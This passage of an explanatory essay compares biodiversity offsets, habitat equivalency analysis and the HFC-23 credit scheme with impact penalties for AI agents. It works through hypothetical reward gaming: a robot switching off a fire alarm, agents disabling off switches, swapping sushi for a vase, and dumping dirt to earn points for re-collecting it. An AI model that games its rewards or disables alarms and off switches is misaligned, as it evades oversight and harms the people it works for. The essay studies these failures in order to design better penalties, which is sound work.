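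The results were worse when researchers compared sites in more detail. Only three of the studies examined whether an offset matched the lost site in its mix of species or in the type, quality and structure of its habitat, and all three reported failure. In the English city of Bath, new roosts replaced those of brown long-eared bats but not those of common pipistrelles, so whether the repair was adequate depended on the species. An offset at Sydney Olympic Park was a clearer success. Researchers measured the population of a threatened frog directly and found no net loss, after developers had created about 19 times as much frog habitat as they destroyed.

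None of the four studies of forests or forest species found that offsets had achieved no net loss. All four were in Australia, and most of the offsets relied on averted loss, so the failures may have more to do with averted loss than with forests. The more favourable results from Ambatovy came three years later.

Research on ecological restoration offers much more data, though most of it doesn't concern offsets. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012) combined 124 studies that compared 621 restored or newly created wetlands with 556 less disturbed reference wetlands. Water levels and flooding matched the reference sites almost immediately. Biological structure, meaning the abundance and variety of plants and animals, reached only 77% of the reference level on average. Biogeochemical function, which includes storing carbon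 and cycling nitrogen, reached 74% after 50 to 100 years.

The biological results at 100 years come from only three sites, and the chemical results beyond 50 years from only seven wetlands. The evidence is stronger for younger wetlands in temperate climates, with data on 302 of them. Their plants and animals appeared to have recovered within five years, so a regulator who counted species in the fifth year would have approved such a wetland, even though chemical function was still at 79% of the reference level after 30 years.

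Moreno-Mateos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the wetlands were recovering slowly or had settled into a different state. A slow recovery eventually produces an equivalent wetland, although people and wildlife go without one in the meantime. But a wetland that has settled into a different state may never become equivalent, even with more time or a sturdier fence.

*Restoration Enhances Wetland Biodiversity and Ecosystem Service Supply, but Results Are Context-Dependent* (Meli, Rey Benayas and colleagues, 2014) reports better recovery. It analysed 70 studies from 14 countries and found no significant difference in biodiversity between restored and natural wetlands. Vertebrate diversity was 37% higher in the restored ones. But the services that wetlands provide, such as regulating the climate and protecting soil, were 13% lower overall, and climate regulation was 30% lower. The two wetland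 analyses differ on how well plants and animals recover, but both found that chemical functions were weaker in restored wetlands.

Whether a forest counts as recovered can depend heavily on what is measured. *A global review of past land use, climate, and active vs. passive* (Meli, Holl and colleagues, 2017) combined 166 studies of forests recovering from farming, logging or mining, with a median recovery time of 18.5 years. It compared these forests with intact ones, or with the same sites before the damage.

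| Measure | Recovered forest as a share of reference forest (95% confidence interval) | Recovered forest needed to match 100 hectares of reference forest |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance of plants and animals | 146% (124–172%) | 68 hectares |
| Diversity | 83% (69–100%) | 120 hectares |
| Biogeochemical function | 81% (70–95%) | 123 hectares |

The last column uses the averages as exchange rates, which is generous to the developer because it credits everything in the recovered forest to the repair. This method also assumes that diversity can be added up hectare by hectare. Even so, a regulator who counted plants and animals would ask for little more than half as much forest as one who measured carbon and nutrients. Most of these forests also grew back without anyone planting them. Damaged forests can evidently recover a great deal, but a developer's replacement may still not match a particular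 forest.

### Impact measures as units of exchange

The deviation measure in an impact penalty does the same job as a habitat score. It turns many changes into one number, and the method of combining them determines which trades an agent can make. Krakovna and colleagues give a general formula that covers both relative reachability and attainable utility:

d(s, baseline) = sum over x of w_x × f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(s))

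Each x is something the agent might want to do, such as reach a particular state (relative reachability) or pursue a particular goal (attainable utility). V_x(s) is how well the agent could do it from state s, w_x is its weight, and f determines how gains and losses count.

Suppose an action raises the agent's ability to reach goal A by 5 and lowers its ability to reach goal B by 5, and both goals have a weight of 1.

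| How f treats a change | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its sign | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ignores its sign (attainable utility preservation) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Counts only decreases (relative reachability) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With signed changes, the agent can offset damage to B by improving A, just as a developer can use undergrowth to offset the loss of old trees. The other two versions of f remove the minus sign before adding the changes, so a gain in A can't cancel the damage to B. This has the same effect as a like-for-like rule that treats every goal as a separate type of habitat.

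Designers can allow such trades by accident. For example, they might try to prevent damage by penalizing an agent for losing *empowerment*, which measures how much control it has over its future, roughly by how many different states it can reliably reach. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent's empowerment could stay the same if it replaced the sushi on a restaurant's conveyor belt with a vase. It would lose the states that involve the sushi but gain as many that involve the vase, so it would not be penalized.

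One drawback of refusing these trades is that attainable utility preservation penalizes the agent 5 points for improving A, which can discourage changes that people would welcome. Overman and Bayati give one reason to accept this, which is that penalizing change in either direction helps avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. A penalty only for decreases leaves the agent free to improve things, but it also led agents to disable their off switches in the experiments described earlier.

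Neither version stops an agent from substituting one thing for another within a single goal. If an agent had run the Hume Highway offset with the number of available hollows as its goal, it would have had no penalty left once it put up the last nest box.

A longer list of goals helps only if the designer's description of the world includes the damage. Turner and colleagues' random goals worked well in gridworlds because the simulator recorded every object on every square. If it had not recorded whether a vase was the original, no number of random goals would have detected a replacement.

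The designer also decides how much each kind of damage counts relative to the others, sometimes without realising it. In attainable utility preservation, multiplying a goal's rewards by 100 doesn't change how an agent would pursue that goal, but it makes any change to the goal count 100 times as much. The formula divides the penalty by the total reward available if the agent does nothing, which corrects the overall size of the penalty but not the balance between goals. Suppose the agent could earn 10 points under each of two goals. Halving either amount adds a penalty of 5/20 = 0.25. If the designer multiplies the first goal's rewards by 100, the penalty for halving them rises to 500/1,010, or about 0.5. The penalty for halving the second goal's rewards falls to 5/1,010, or about 0.005, so the agent can now damage that goal with almost no penalty.

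In relative reachability, how heavily one effect is penalized compared with another depends on how finely the designer describes each object. Suppose a room contains a chair that can stand on any of ten squares and a vase that is either whole or broken, which makes 20 states. Breaking the vase puts ten of them permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5 if the number of steps doesn't matter. Wedging the chair in a corner for good puts 18 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.9. An agent that had to do one or the other would break the vase. If the designer had recorded only whether the chair was in the corner, there would be four states, and the penalty for each accident would be 0.5.

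Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, and learning those weights from human feedback. England's distinctiveness scores do something similar for habitats. Duffus and colleagues' traps show why a designer should test such weights on damage that wasn't used to set them. For example, people could inspect the results of 100 agent runs without seeing the penalties, and list every loss they would mind. If runs with the same penalty differ as much as English grasslands with the same score, the measure omits something important.

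### When the original matters

A replacement may be worth less than the original even if it matches in every measurable respect. The philosopher Robert Elliot argued this in "Faking Nature" (1982), in response to mining companies that promised to restore the land they dug up. Their promises relied on what Elliot called the "restoration thesis", that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying something valuable now. He granted for the sake of argument that the restoration might be perfect, with every plant and dune back in place.

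His argument relies on a comparison with art. Someone who is promised a Vermeer and receives an exact replica has reason to be disappointed, even if no expert could tell the two apart, because part of a painting's value lies in who made it and how. Elliot held that part of a natural place's value similarly comes from having developed without human design, in an unbroken history that began before people arrived. A mining company can put back the plants but not that history, so the restored land lacks something the original had. Elliot did not think naturalness was the only source of a place's value, and he accepted that restored land is better than an abandoned mine.

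The philosopher Andrew Light replied in "Ecological Restoration and the Culture of Nature" (2000) that restoring a damaged place can be more like restoring a damaged painting than forging a new one. He distinguished restoration that remedies past harm from restoration used to justify new harm, and thought Elliot's criticism applied mainly to the second. Offsets are still open to that criticism, because a developer offers them to get permission for new damage.

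People have farmed, grazed or logged many of the places that developers build on, so these places may have little untouched history to lose. A meadow that exists because farmers mowed it for centuries was never natural in Elliot's sense, but people may still value its history for other reasons.

People care where some things came from, and a designer can account for that without deciding whether naturalness has value in itself. A household may be attached to a vase because a grandmother owned it. If the designer records whether the original vase is whole, as in the hall example at the start, the robot has a reason to replace the vase if it breaks it, and a stronger reason not to break it.

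For many other things, the history doesn't matter. Few people care which packet of printer paper they have, and an exact copy of a spreadsheet is usually as good as the original. The agent can't always tell by inspecting an object whether its history matters, so it may have to ask. If it can't ask, the designer could follow Lindenmayer and colleagues' advice about hollow-bearing trees and have the agent treat anything without a known substitute as irreplaceable. The agent would then sometimes detour around a vase that nobody would have missed.

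## Charge for the damage done before the repair is complete

A repair can exactly replace what the agent destroyed and still come late. If a robot breaks a household's only kettle on Monday and an identical one arrives on Friday, the household has no kettle for four days. The *interim loss* is whatever is missing between the damage and the completion of the repair.

Interim loss can be large even when recovery is complete. NOAA's *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995), a guide from the US agency responsible for oceans and coasts, gives an example in which a tanker spills oil over 20 acres of salt marsh. For two years the marsh works half as well as before. After replanting, it recovers steadily and is back to normal by the end of the tenth year. The yearly shortfalls add up to 55 acre-years, where an acre-year is what one healthy acre provides in a year. By the guide's calculation, the polluter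 also has to improve 2.38 acres of poor marsh nearby, even though all 20 acres recover.

European law requires polluters to compensate separately for the damage done before a site recovers. Under the European Union's Environmental Liability Directive (2004), a polluter must first return the site to the condition it would have been in without the damage, or as close to it as possible. If the site can't fully recover, the polluter must provide something similar, elsewhere if necessary. The polluter must then make further improvements to compensate for the interim loss, and must do more the longer recovery takes. Paying money to members of the public doesn't count. Similarly, *General compensatory mitigation requirements*, a section of the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR, requires officials who permit the filling of wetlands to demand more than one acre of compensation for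 each acre lost where necessary to make up for the time without a working wetland.

### The recovery debt

Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt*, estimated how much is missing while ecosystems recover, a shortfall they call the *recovery debt*. They used data from 3,035 plots in forests, grasslands, wetlands, rivers, lakes and the sea, most of them damaged by activities such as farming, logging and mining. For each measurement, they took a value near the start of recovery, a later value and a reference value from before the damage or from a similar undisturbed place. They drew a curve between the first two values and calculated the average yearly gap between the curve and the reference value.

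| Measure | Yearly deficit (95% confidence interval) | Average time since recovery began |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance of plants and animals | 46–51% | 22 years |
| Species diversity | 27–33% | 16 years |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% | 24 years |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% | 14 years |

A deficit of about half for 22 years equals the loss from having no plants or animals for ten or eleven years. Former mines had the largest deficits in diversity (32–45%) and carbon (39–62%), which matters because mining companies often rely on offsets.

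These figures may be too high, because the researchers treated values above the reference as harmful. In more than a third of the 3,816 measurements, recovery started above the reference value or stayed above it throughout. Counting the excess as damage makes sense for nitrogen in a polluted lake, but less clearly for a young wood with unusually many saplings. The forest review by Meli and colleagues counted such surpluses as positive and found more plants and animals in recovered forests than in intact ones. The figures could also be too low, because Moreno-Mateos and colleagues expect their few measures to miss some of the damage. Their data come from recovering ecosystems in general, so they don't show how large the debt is on a typical offset site.

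### One hectare over a hundred years

Regulators usually deal with interim loss by raising the multiplier, so that extra habitat later makes up for the habitat missing now. *Habitat equivalency analysis*, the method in the NOAA guide, calculates how much extra the developer or polluter owes. It divides the total that the damaged site fails to provide by the total that one hectare of replacement will provide.

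Suppose a developer destroys a hectare of woodland that would have provided 1 unit of habitat a year for ever. A replacement hectare provides nothing at first, improves evenly for 40 years and then provides 1 unit a year. Over a century, the lost hectare would have provided 100 units. The replacement provides 20 units in its first 40 years, when it averages half a unit a year, and 60 in the next 60 years, for a total of 80. The developer therefore needs 100/80 = 1.25 hectares of replacement woodland. If the regulator counts only the first 50 years, each replacement hectare provides 30 units and the developer needs 50/30 = 1.67 hectares.

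The new woodland eventually makes up for the lost habitat, but it provides very little at first. In year 10, the 1.25 hectares provide only 31% of what the lost hectare would have provided that year. They don't match the lost hectare's yearly amount until year 32, when the total shortfall has reached 16 units. Once mature, the new woodland provides a surplus of 0.25 units a year, so the shortfall isn't made up until year 100.

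No particular year is the right one at which to stop counting. But if the regulator never stops, a multiplier barely above 1 will eventually balance the account, perhaps after thousands of years. Economists avoid this by *discounting*, which means giving less weight to a gain or loss the further it lies in the future. NOAA uses a rate of about 3% a year, on the assumption that people would rather have a resource now than wait for it. If r is the discount rate, applied continuously and for ever, the woodland example gives

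multiplier = 40r / (1 − e^(−40r))

| How the regulator counts | Units lost | Units gained per hectare | Hectares required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years, no discounting | 50 | 30 | 1.67 |
| 100 years, no discounting | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| For ever, 1% a year | 100 | 82.4 | 1.21 |
| For ever, 3% a year | 33.3 | 19.4 | 1.72 |
| For ever, 5% a year | 20 | 8.6 | 2.31 |

A low discount rate gives more weight to the distant future, which reduces the developer's obligation because the loss is immediate and most of the gain comes later. The obligation for the oiled marsh is even more sensitive to the rate. At 3%, the loss comes to 50.84 acre-years and each improved acre provides 21.32, which gives the guide's figure of 2.38 acres. At 1%, the same calculation gives only about 0.75 acres, because the improved marsh provides benefits forever and the damage lasts less than ten years.

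Multipliers grow quickly when a replacement has several shortcomings. *A method for calculating minimum biodiversity offset multipliers accounting for time discounting* (Laitila, Moilanen and Pouzols, 2014) considers a permanent loss and a replacement that starts working ten years later. At a discount rate of 5%, the developer must provide at least 1.6 hectares for each one lost. If the replacement also lasts only ten years, the minimum rises to 3.9. If it is also only a fifth as good as the original, the minimum is 19.6. Developers often provide much less. The paper cites research on Canadian habitat projects in which official requirements called for an average of 6.8 units of area for each one lost, but developers delivered 1.5.

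### Allowing for uncertain repairs

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows exactly how the replacement will develop. Van der Lee, Brook and Koops (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Biodiversity Offset Multipliers*, calculate how much larger an offset should be when this is uncertain. They describe the loss and the gain as ranges of possible values, some more likely than others. A computer repeatedly draws one value from each range and divides the loss by the gain to get the multiplier that would have been just large enough in that case. A regulator who will accept a 10% risk of net loss chooses a multiplier at least as large as 90% of these results.

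In one of their examples, a project destroys five hectares of riverside habitat. The developer could create ponds and channels nearby, which should be just as productive per hectare, though the outcome is quite uncertain. To be 90% confident of no net loss, the developer would need to create 10.31 hectares, about 2.06 times the area destroyed.

In the simulations, offsets that exactly matched the expected loss achieved no net loss only about half the time, and about 30% of the time in the worst case. Offsets often do worse than their average because a few very successful ones pull the average up. The multipliers needed to correct for this ranged from 1.05 to 6.98, depending on the uncertainty and how much risk the regulator would accept. When a project had one reliable offset and one unreliable one, enlarging the unreliable one took more than twice as much compensation in total.

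These multipliers leave out the time that habitat takes to mature. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend calculating a separate multiplier for delay and multiplying the two. If the woodland replacement were as uncertain as the ponds, a developer would need 1.72 × 2.06 = 3.5 hectares for each hectare destroyed. The result depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty, and the researchers admit that few projects have enough monitoring data to supply them. A multiplier also can't rescue an offset that fails completely, because a larger area would still provide no habitat.

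### What extra land cannot replace

Some interim losses are permanent. Suppose a beetle in the lost woodland needs at least half a unit of habitat a year to survive, and has nowhere else to go. With 1.25 hectares of replacement woodland, it wouldn't have that much until year 16, and if it died out before then, a surplus in year 80 wouldn't bring it back. Providing half a unit by the end of the first year would take 20 hectares, and on the first day no area would be enough. Even the 20-hectare figure is optimistic, because it treats 20 hectares of saplings as equivalent to half a hectare of old trees.

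NOAA's guide excludes such cases by limiting habitat equivalency analysis to changes small enough that each unit keeps the same value. Its counterexample is salmon in Alaska, where an extra pound of fish may be worth far more when the harvest has failed than when fish are plentiful. The same limit applies to animal populations. After an oil spill kills ducks, NOAA may count the "lost duck-years" and look for projects that supply as many. That works for a common duck, but if the spill kills the last breeding pair in the area, a larger pond won't produce any more of them.

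The people who suffer an interim loss may also differ from those who enjoy the later surplus. Someone who is 60 when the developer fells the wood will probably never walk in a mature replacement. NOAA's guide tells officials to consider who loses and who gains, although the calculation doesn't distinguish between them.

Interim losses also accumulate if developers keep clearing habitat. Wells, Börger and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing biodiversity offsetting for habitat succession and colonization dynamics*, simulated a landscape of 1,000 patches over 500 years. At the start, a fifth of the patches had 50-year-old trees and were open to development, some had 200-year-old trees and were protected, and the rest had no trees. Developers repeatedly cleared patches and planted young trees on others. The researchers ran 100,000 scenarios, randomly varying how many patches developers cleared,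 how many they planted in return, how long they protected those, and several other settings.

Landscape quality, measured by the average age of the trees, stayed at or above its starting level throughout in at most 4% of scenarios. Only 12% met a second target, which was to keep at least 95% of the original number of mature patches (those with trees aged 50 or more) throughout. Of the scenarios that met this second target for the first ten years, and so would have satisfied a regulator who checked it then, 82% failed later. A newly planted patch takes 50 years to mature, so in many scenarios the losses built up for decades before the first replacements counted.

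No single multiplier worked at every rate of clearing. When developers cleared habitat slowly, planting at least 1.5 patches for each one cleared and protecting them for at least 30 years kept the quality of unprotected habitat near its starting level in at least 95% of scenarios. At a medium rate, the same result required about four patches for each one cleared and 75 years of protection. At a high rate, no combination of planting and protection was as reliable.

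Species that depend on older woodland did worst. Among species that can also live in very old forest, those able to move into woods no more than about 30 years old kept at least 95% of their original number of occupied patches in 79% of scenarios, compared with 21% for those that needed older woods.

The simulation is better evidence of what tends to go wrong in real schemes than of how often they succeed, so the 4% figure isn't an estimate of their success rate. Wells and colleagues chose ranges for their settings that covered both current practice and possible future policies, and many of the random combinations would make poor policy. The landscape target was also strict, since even a brief dip counted as failure.

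The surest way to avoid interim loss is to finish the replacement before causing the damage. Van der Lee and colleagues call this the ideal, partly because a regulator can then measure the gain instead of predicting it. American wetland rules generally favour banks because a bank can't sell credits until it has reached certain milestones, which shortens the time without a working wetland. But Dorrough, Sinclair and Oliver (2019), in *Expert predictions of changes in vegetation condition reveal perceived risks*, report that offset schemes almost always rely on gains that come after the damage. The 29 experts they consulted in Australia expected only modest improvements on offset sites after 20 years, and none at some sites.

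### An alarm that is off for an hour

Whether an agent is penalized for damage done before it completes a repair depends on when its designer calculates the penalty. Suppose a robot is sanding floors in an office building during an eight-hour night shift, and the dust keeps setting off the fire alarm. The robot can switch the alarm off, sand for an hour without interruption and switch it back on. Doing so earns it 5 extra points. The designer uses an initial inaction baseline, so the penalty compares the robot's night with one in which the alarm stays on.

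A *final-state penalty* depends only on the state of things when the robot finishes. If the designer deducts 6 points when the alarm is off at the end of the shift, a robot that turns it back on before then loses nothing and keeps the 5 extra points, even if the alarm was off for seven hours and 59 minutes.

A *per-step penalty* applies for as long as the difference lasts. If the designer deducts 0.1 points for each minute that the alarm is off, the robot loses 6 points in an hour and would score higher by putting up with the interruptions. If it switches the alarm off anyway, switching it back on sooner saves 0.1 points per minute.

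The designer can also discount the per-step penalty, as training methods commonly do with all future rewards. The table compares the other designs with a penalty discounted by 1% a minute from the moment the robot switches the alarm off.

| Penalty | Off for 1 hour, then restored | Off for 4 hours, then restored | Off for all 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state only | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Charge refunded on repair, no discounting | 0 | 0 | 6 |
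| Every minute, no discounting | 6 | 24 | 48 |
| Every minute, discounted | 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline, counting only losses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first two designs put no net penalty on temporary harm. *All's Well That Ends Well* uses the refund, so the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. Discounting could leave some penalty in place after a refund. A robot that lost 6 points and got 6 back an hour later would lose 2.7 points overall, because at a discount of 1% a minute the refund would be worth only 3.3 by then. But the formula in *All's Well That Ends Well* has an extra factor of γ that cancels this loss exactly, so an hour without an alarm again carries no net penalty.

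The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for switching the alarm off, but not for how long it stays off. Repeated penalties would be appropriate here because each minute without an alarm is a further loss. An inaction rollout doesn't help, since the robot still gains nothing by restoring the alarm, just as the car gains nothing by braking at the red light. Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial inaction baseline for this reason.

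Discounting is useful when damage never ends. At 0.1 points a minute, the penalty for a broken vase would grow without limit, but a discount of 1% a minute limits the total to 10 points. However, most of that penalty builds up within a few hours, so once the alarm has been off for four hours, leaving it off for another four adds only 0.8 points.

Discounting also reduces the penalty for postponed harm. If the robot sets a timer to switch the alarm off for an hour, starting seven hours from now, the penalty today is only 0.07 points. If the robot also has to wait seven hours for its reward, the reward shrinks in proportion and the choice is the same as before, so the danger arises when the reward comes now and the harm comes later. Land developers who clear the land first can't exploit discounting this way. Discounting only raises their penalty for a late repair. A designer can reduce the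 problem by discounting more slowly. At 0.01% a minute, the penalty for an hour without the alarm is 5.98 points if the hour starts now and 5.74 if it starts in seven hours.

For an alarm, a per-step penalty with little or no discounting is therefore the best of these designs, though it still needs a sensible rate. The danger is that a fire breaks out unnoticed during that hour, and switching the alarm back on won't repair the damage. If the designer penalized the robot only for burnt buildings, and the chance of a fire were one in 100,000 an hour, the robot could spend 10,000 hours of training without an alarm and probably never see a fire. Penalizing every minute the alarm is off teaches the robot about the risk even when there is no fire.

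A constant rate is also wrong for some kinds of harm, for the same reason that habitat equivalency analysis fails when salmon are scarce. At a constant rate, switching off a hospital ventilator for ten minutes incurs the same penalty as switching it off for one minute on ten different days, but the ten-minute outage is far more likely to kill the patient. The rate would have to rise the longer the ventilator was off, and the designer would have to include how long it has been off in the description of the world. Once the patient dies, the penalty should treat the loss as permanent.

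The per-step penalty also applies to changes the designer wants, such as the sanded floor, so the designer has to combine it with one of Krakovna's methods for protecting task effects. If the designer restarts the baseline when the floor is finished, the alarm has to be back on by then, or the robot will no longer be penalized for leaving it off.

The robot may be able to avoid the interim loss more easily than a developer who has to wait for trees to grow. Before it switches off the building's alarm, it could put up a portable heat detector, which dust is less likely to set off. If the designer penalizes every minute in which the building has no working fire alarm, a robot that does this avoids the penalty and keeps the 5 extra points. If the penalty depends only on the final state, the robot has no reason to put up the detector.

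## Prevent the agent from profiting by causing damage and repairing it

In the examples so far, the agent caused damage while pursuing another goal, such as sanding a floor, and repaired the damage afterwards. If the designer rewards repairs, the agent may also cause damage in order to repair it. A robot that earns a point for every patch of dirt it collects can empty its bag onto the carpet and collect the dirt again. Similarly, in the 2000s, chemical factories produced extra waste gas so that they could sell carbon credits for destroying it.

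### Making gas to destroy it

The gas was HFC-23 (trifluoromethane), a by-product of making HCFC-22, which manufacturers use in air conditioners, insulating foam and some plastics. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Polluters in richer countries could buy the credits and then emit that much more. HFC-23 traps so much heat that destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*).

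Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016). Plants made a large profit at lower prices too. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group, reported that the World Bank had been involved in buying almost 129 million of these credits for €775 million, or about €6 each. At that price, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned about €70,000 and cost less than €12,000. An incinerator cost about $13.6 million, and even the smallest project studied by Munnings and colleagues could have earned that back in about a year before tax. Every eligible plant joined, although China taxed the revenue at 65%.

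A plant could increase this income by making more HCFC-22 or by running its process less carefully, so that more of the output was waste. The best plant that Munnings and colleagues mention made 1.37 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, and others made more than 4. Carbon Market Watch's *Double standards on offsets in EU legislation* (2013) gives an average of 2.9 for registered projects. At that rate, the waste from each tonne of HCFC-22 was worth about 340 credits, or €2,000 at the World Bank's price.

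Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. The amount of HCFC-22 they made also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. Carbon Market Watch noted that many plants produced almost exactly as much as they could claim for, although their output had varied before the scheme. One Chinese plant sharply cut or stopped production when it had used up its credits for the period.

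The evidence from Russia is easier to interpret. Plants there earned credits under a related scheme, Joint Implementation, for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied these plants in 2015, and Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes their results. Before it could earn credits, a plant in Perm produced 2 tonnes of waste SF6 for every 100 tonnes it made to sell. Between 2008 and 2010, it produced 16.9 tonnes of waste for every 100. Customer demand might explain a rise in refrigerant production, but it doesn't explain this rise in waste, because nobody was buying the waste and the useful output had not risen to match.

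Schneider estimated that Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many. Only 3% of Joint Implementation credits came from projects with international oversight, because host countries could choose whether to ask for it.

### What the regulators changed

The first two versions of the CDM's rules limited the waste rate a plant could claim for but not its production, so a plant that doubled its output of HCFC-22 could double its credits. The next three versions set a fixed yearly limit: the plant's highest past output multiplied by its lowest past waste rate or 3%, whichever was lower. A plant that had made up to 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year at a waste rate of 3% could claim for 300 tonnes of HFC-23, or 3.51 million credits.

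The regulators calculated these limits from production up to 2004, but they had announced the scheme in 2003. Managers therefore had at least a year in which they could raise their future limits by making more waste. Michael Wara, an environmental-law researcher at Stanford, found evidence that some of them did.

A sixth version lowered the maximum waste rate to 1%, which would leave the plant in the example with 1.17 million credits. Since even the best plants produced more waste than that, no plant could earn extra credits by running its process badly. Plants could still earn extra credits by making more HCFC-22, up to their limits. By then the credits were losing buyers. From December 2012, New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits, and the European Union did the same after April 2013.

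### Credits for nothing and reductions for free

Munnings and colleagues estimated the scheme's effect on total emissions by comparing the credits of 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico, with what those plants would probably have emitted between 2006 and 2013 without the scheme. Some credits were for gas that the plants would not otherwise have produced. When a polluter elsewhere used such a credit, total emissions rose.

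But the fixed limits also led plants to destroy some gas without earning credits for it. Demand for HCFC-22 was growing, so a plant might well have produced more waste gas than its limit covered. It had to destroy the excess too to earn any credits, and it was willing to because destroying the rest was so profitable.

| Assumed growth in HFC-23 without the scheme | Credited but not a real reduction (tonnes) | Real reduction but not credited (tonnes) | Net effect on emissions (tonnes) |
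|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

In the intermediate scenario, which Munnings and colleagues consider the most likely, the two errors nearly cancel, so they concluded that the scheme probably had little net effect on emissions. The estimate is fragile because the intermediate scenario relies on one expert's view of how fast a single plant might grow. The low scenario assumes that plants would soon have installed incinerators without credits, but the researchers knew of no plant in a developing country that had done so. Across their assumptions, the estimated effect ranged from an extra 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to a saving of 555 million.

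The incentive to make waste still did harm, despite the near-balance. Munnings and colleagues calculated that, in the intermediate scenario, the scheme would have saved 5,129 tonnes of HFC-23 if no plant had manipulated its limit or its output. That is equivalent to about 76 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The plants' response to the incentive cancelled almost all of that saving.

Issuing credits was also an expensive way to destroy gas. Incinerators for all 19 registered projects would have cost about $260 million, at $13.6 million each. The 540 million credits those projects received would have been worth €3.2 billion at €6 each.

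### Why a regulator keeps paying

In a comment on Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, published under the same title, Calel (2011) argued that better estimates would not have solved the problem. Suppose a factory would emit 100 tonnes of gas without an incinerator and 1 tonne with one, and its owner would run the factory only if the credits made it profitable. The regulator knows all this and would prefer no factory. But once the factory is running, granting the credits cuts emissions from 100 tonnes to 1, so the regulator grants them. The owner can predict this and starts production.

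A threat to refuse would work only if the owner believed it. Calel thought that repeated dealings wouldn't make it more believable, because an owner who always starts production does best against a regulator who always gives in. The CDM did make one such commitment by excluding plants that had not operated for at least three years before the scheme. That removed the reason to build new plants for the credits, but existing plants could still produce more.

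An agent's designer can commit more easily, by fixing the reward rule before training and applying it automatically. An operator who deals with a deployed agent case by case may be in the regulator's position. If an agent has corrupted a database and needs more computing time to restore it, the operator will probably grant the time. An agent that values computing time could learn to rely on the operator granting it.

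Another remedy is to require the repair without making it profitable. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the American environmental group NRDC, proposed making destruction of the gas a condition of permission to run an HCFC-22 plant. Plants in developing countries that got no help from the CDM would receive only enough money to cover the extra cost. A plant would then gain nothing by producing more waste.

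### When the cycle pays

Suppose an agent causes an amount of damage D, which lasts τ steps before the agent repairs it. The designer deducts λ points per step for each unit of damage and pays a reward g for the repair. If the actions themselves cost the agent c points in time or energy, the cycle pays whenever

g > λDτ + c

With g = 1, λ = 0.2, D = 1 and τ = 2, a cleaning robot that empties its bag onto the carpet loses 0.4 points while the dirt is on the floor and earns 1 point for collecting it. It gains 0.6 points, not counting the points it loses for acting. Cleaning a room with ten patches of dirt once earns 10 points, but the robot can keep dumping and collecting dirt all day. The chemical plants had even better terms, because the CDM charged them nothing for making the gas, which amounts to λ = 0.

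Raising λ above 0.5 makes this cycle unprofitable, even if acting doesn't itself reduce the robot's reward. But a robot that collects the dirt after one step halves its penalty, and λ would then have to exceed 1. The per-step penalty that worked well for the fire alarm is therefore weakest against an agent that repairs its damage quickly. A single penalty at the moment of dumping, like the stepwise baseline's, doesn't depend on how soon the robot collects the dirt, but it also has to exceed the reward for collecting. A λ that high may stop the robot from doing useful work.

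The incentive is stronger if the dirt was there when the robot arrived and the designer penalizes all differences from an initial inaction baseline. The room is still dirty in that baseline, so the robot loses 0.2 points for every step that the carpet is clean. Putting the dirt back for two steps saves 0.4 points, and collecting it again earns another point, for a gain of 1.4.

Changing what the designer rewards is safer. The table compares several rewards for a robot that dumps one patch of dirt on a clean carpet and collects it two steps later. The comparison ignores discounting and any penalty for the robot's actions.

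| What the designer rewards or charges | Gain from one cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 point for each patch collected | 1 |
| The same, minus 0.2 points per step while the dirt is there | 0.6 |
| The same reward, minus a single charge of 0.2 for dumping | 0.8 |
| 1 point for each patch collected, minus 1 for each patch dumped | 0 |
| 1 point for each step that the carpet is clean | −2 |

Krakovna recommended the last design for protecting task effects. The robot still has a reason to clean a dirty carpet, and to do it quickly, but it can only lose points by dirtying a clean one.

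A designer could also reward each repair only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that an agent can't collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, although the bonus can still change which plans the agent prefers. For the cleaning robot, the designer might list the patches of dirt at the start of the shift and reward the robot once for cleaning each. If the robot can predict when the designer makes the list, it has a reason to spread dirt beforehand, just as the factories had a reason to raise their output before 2004.

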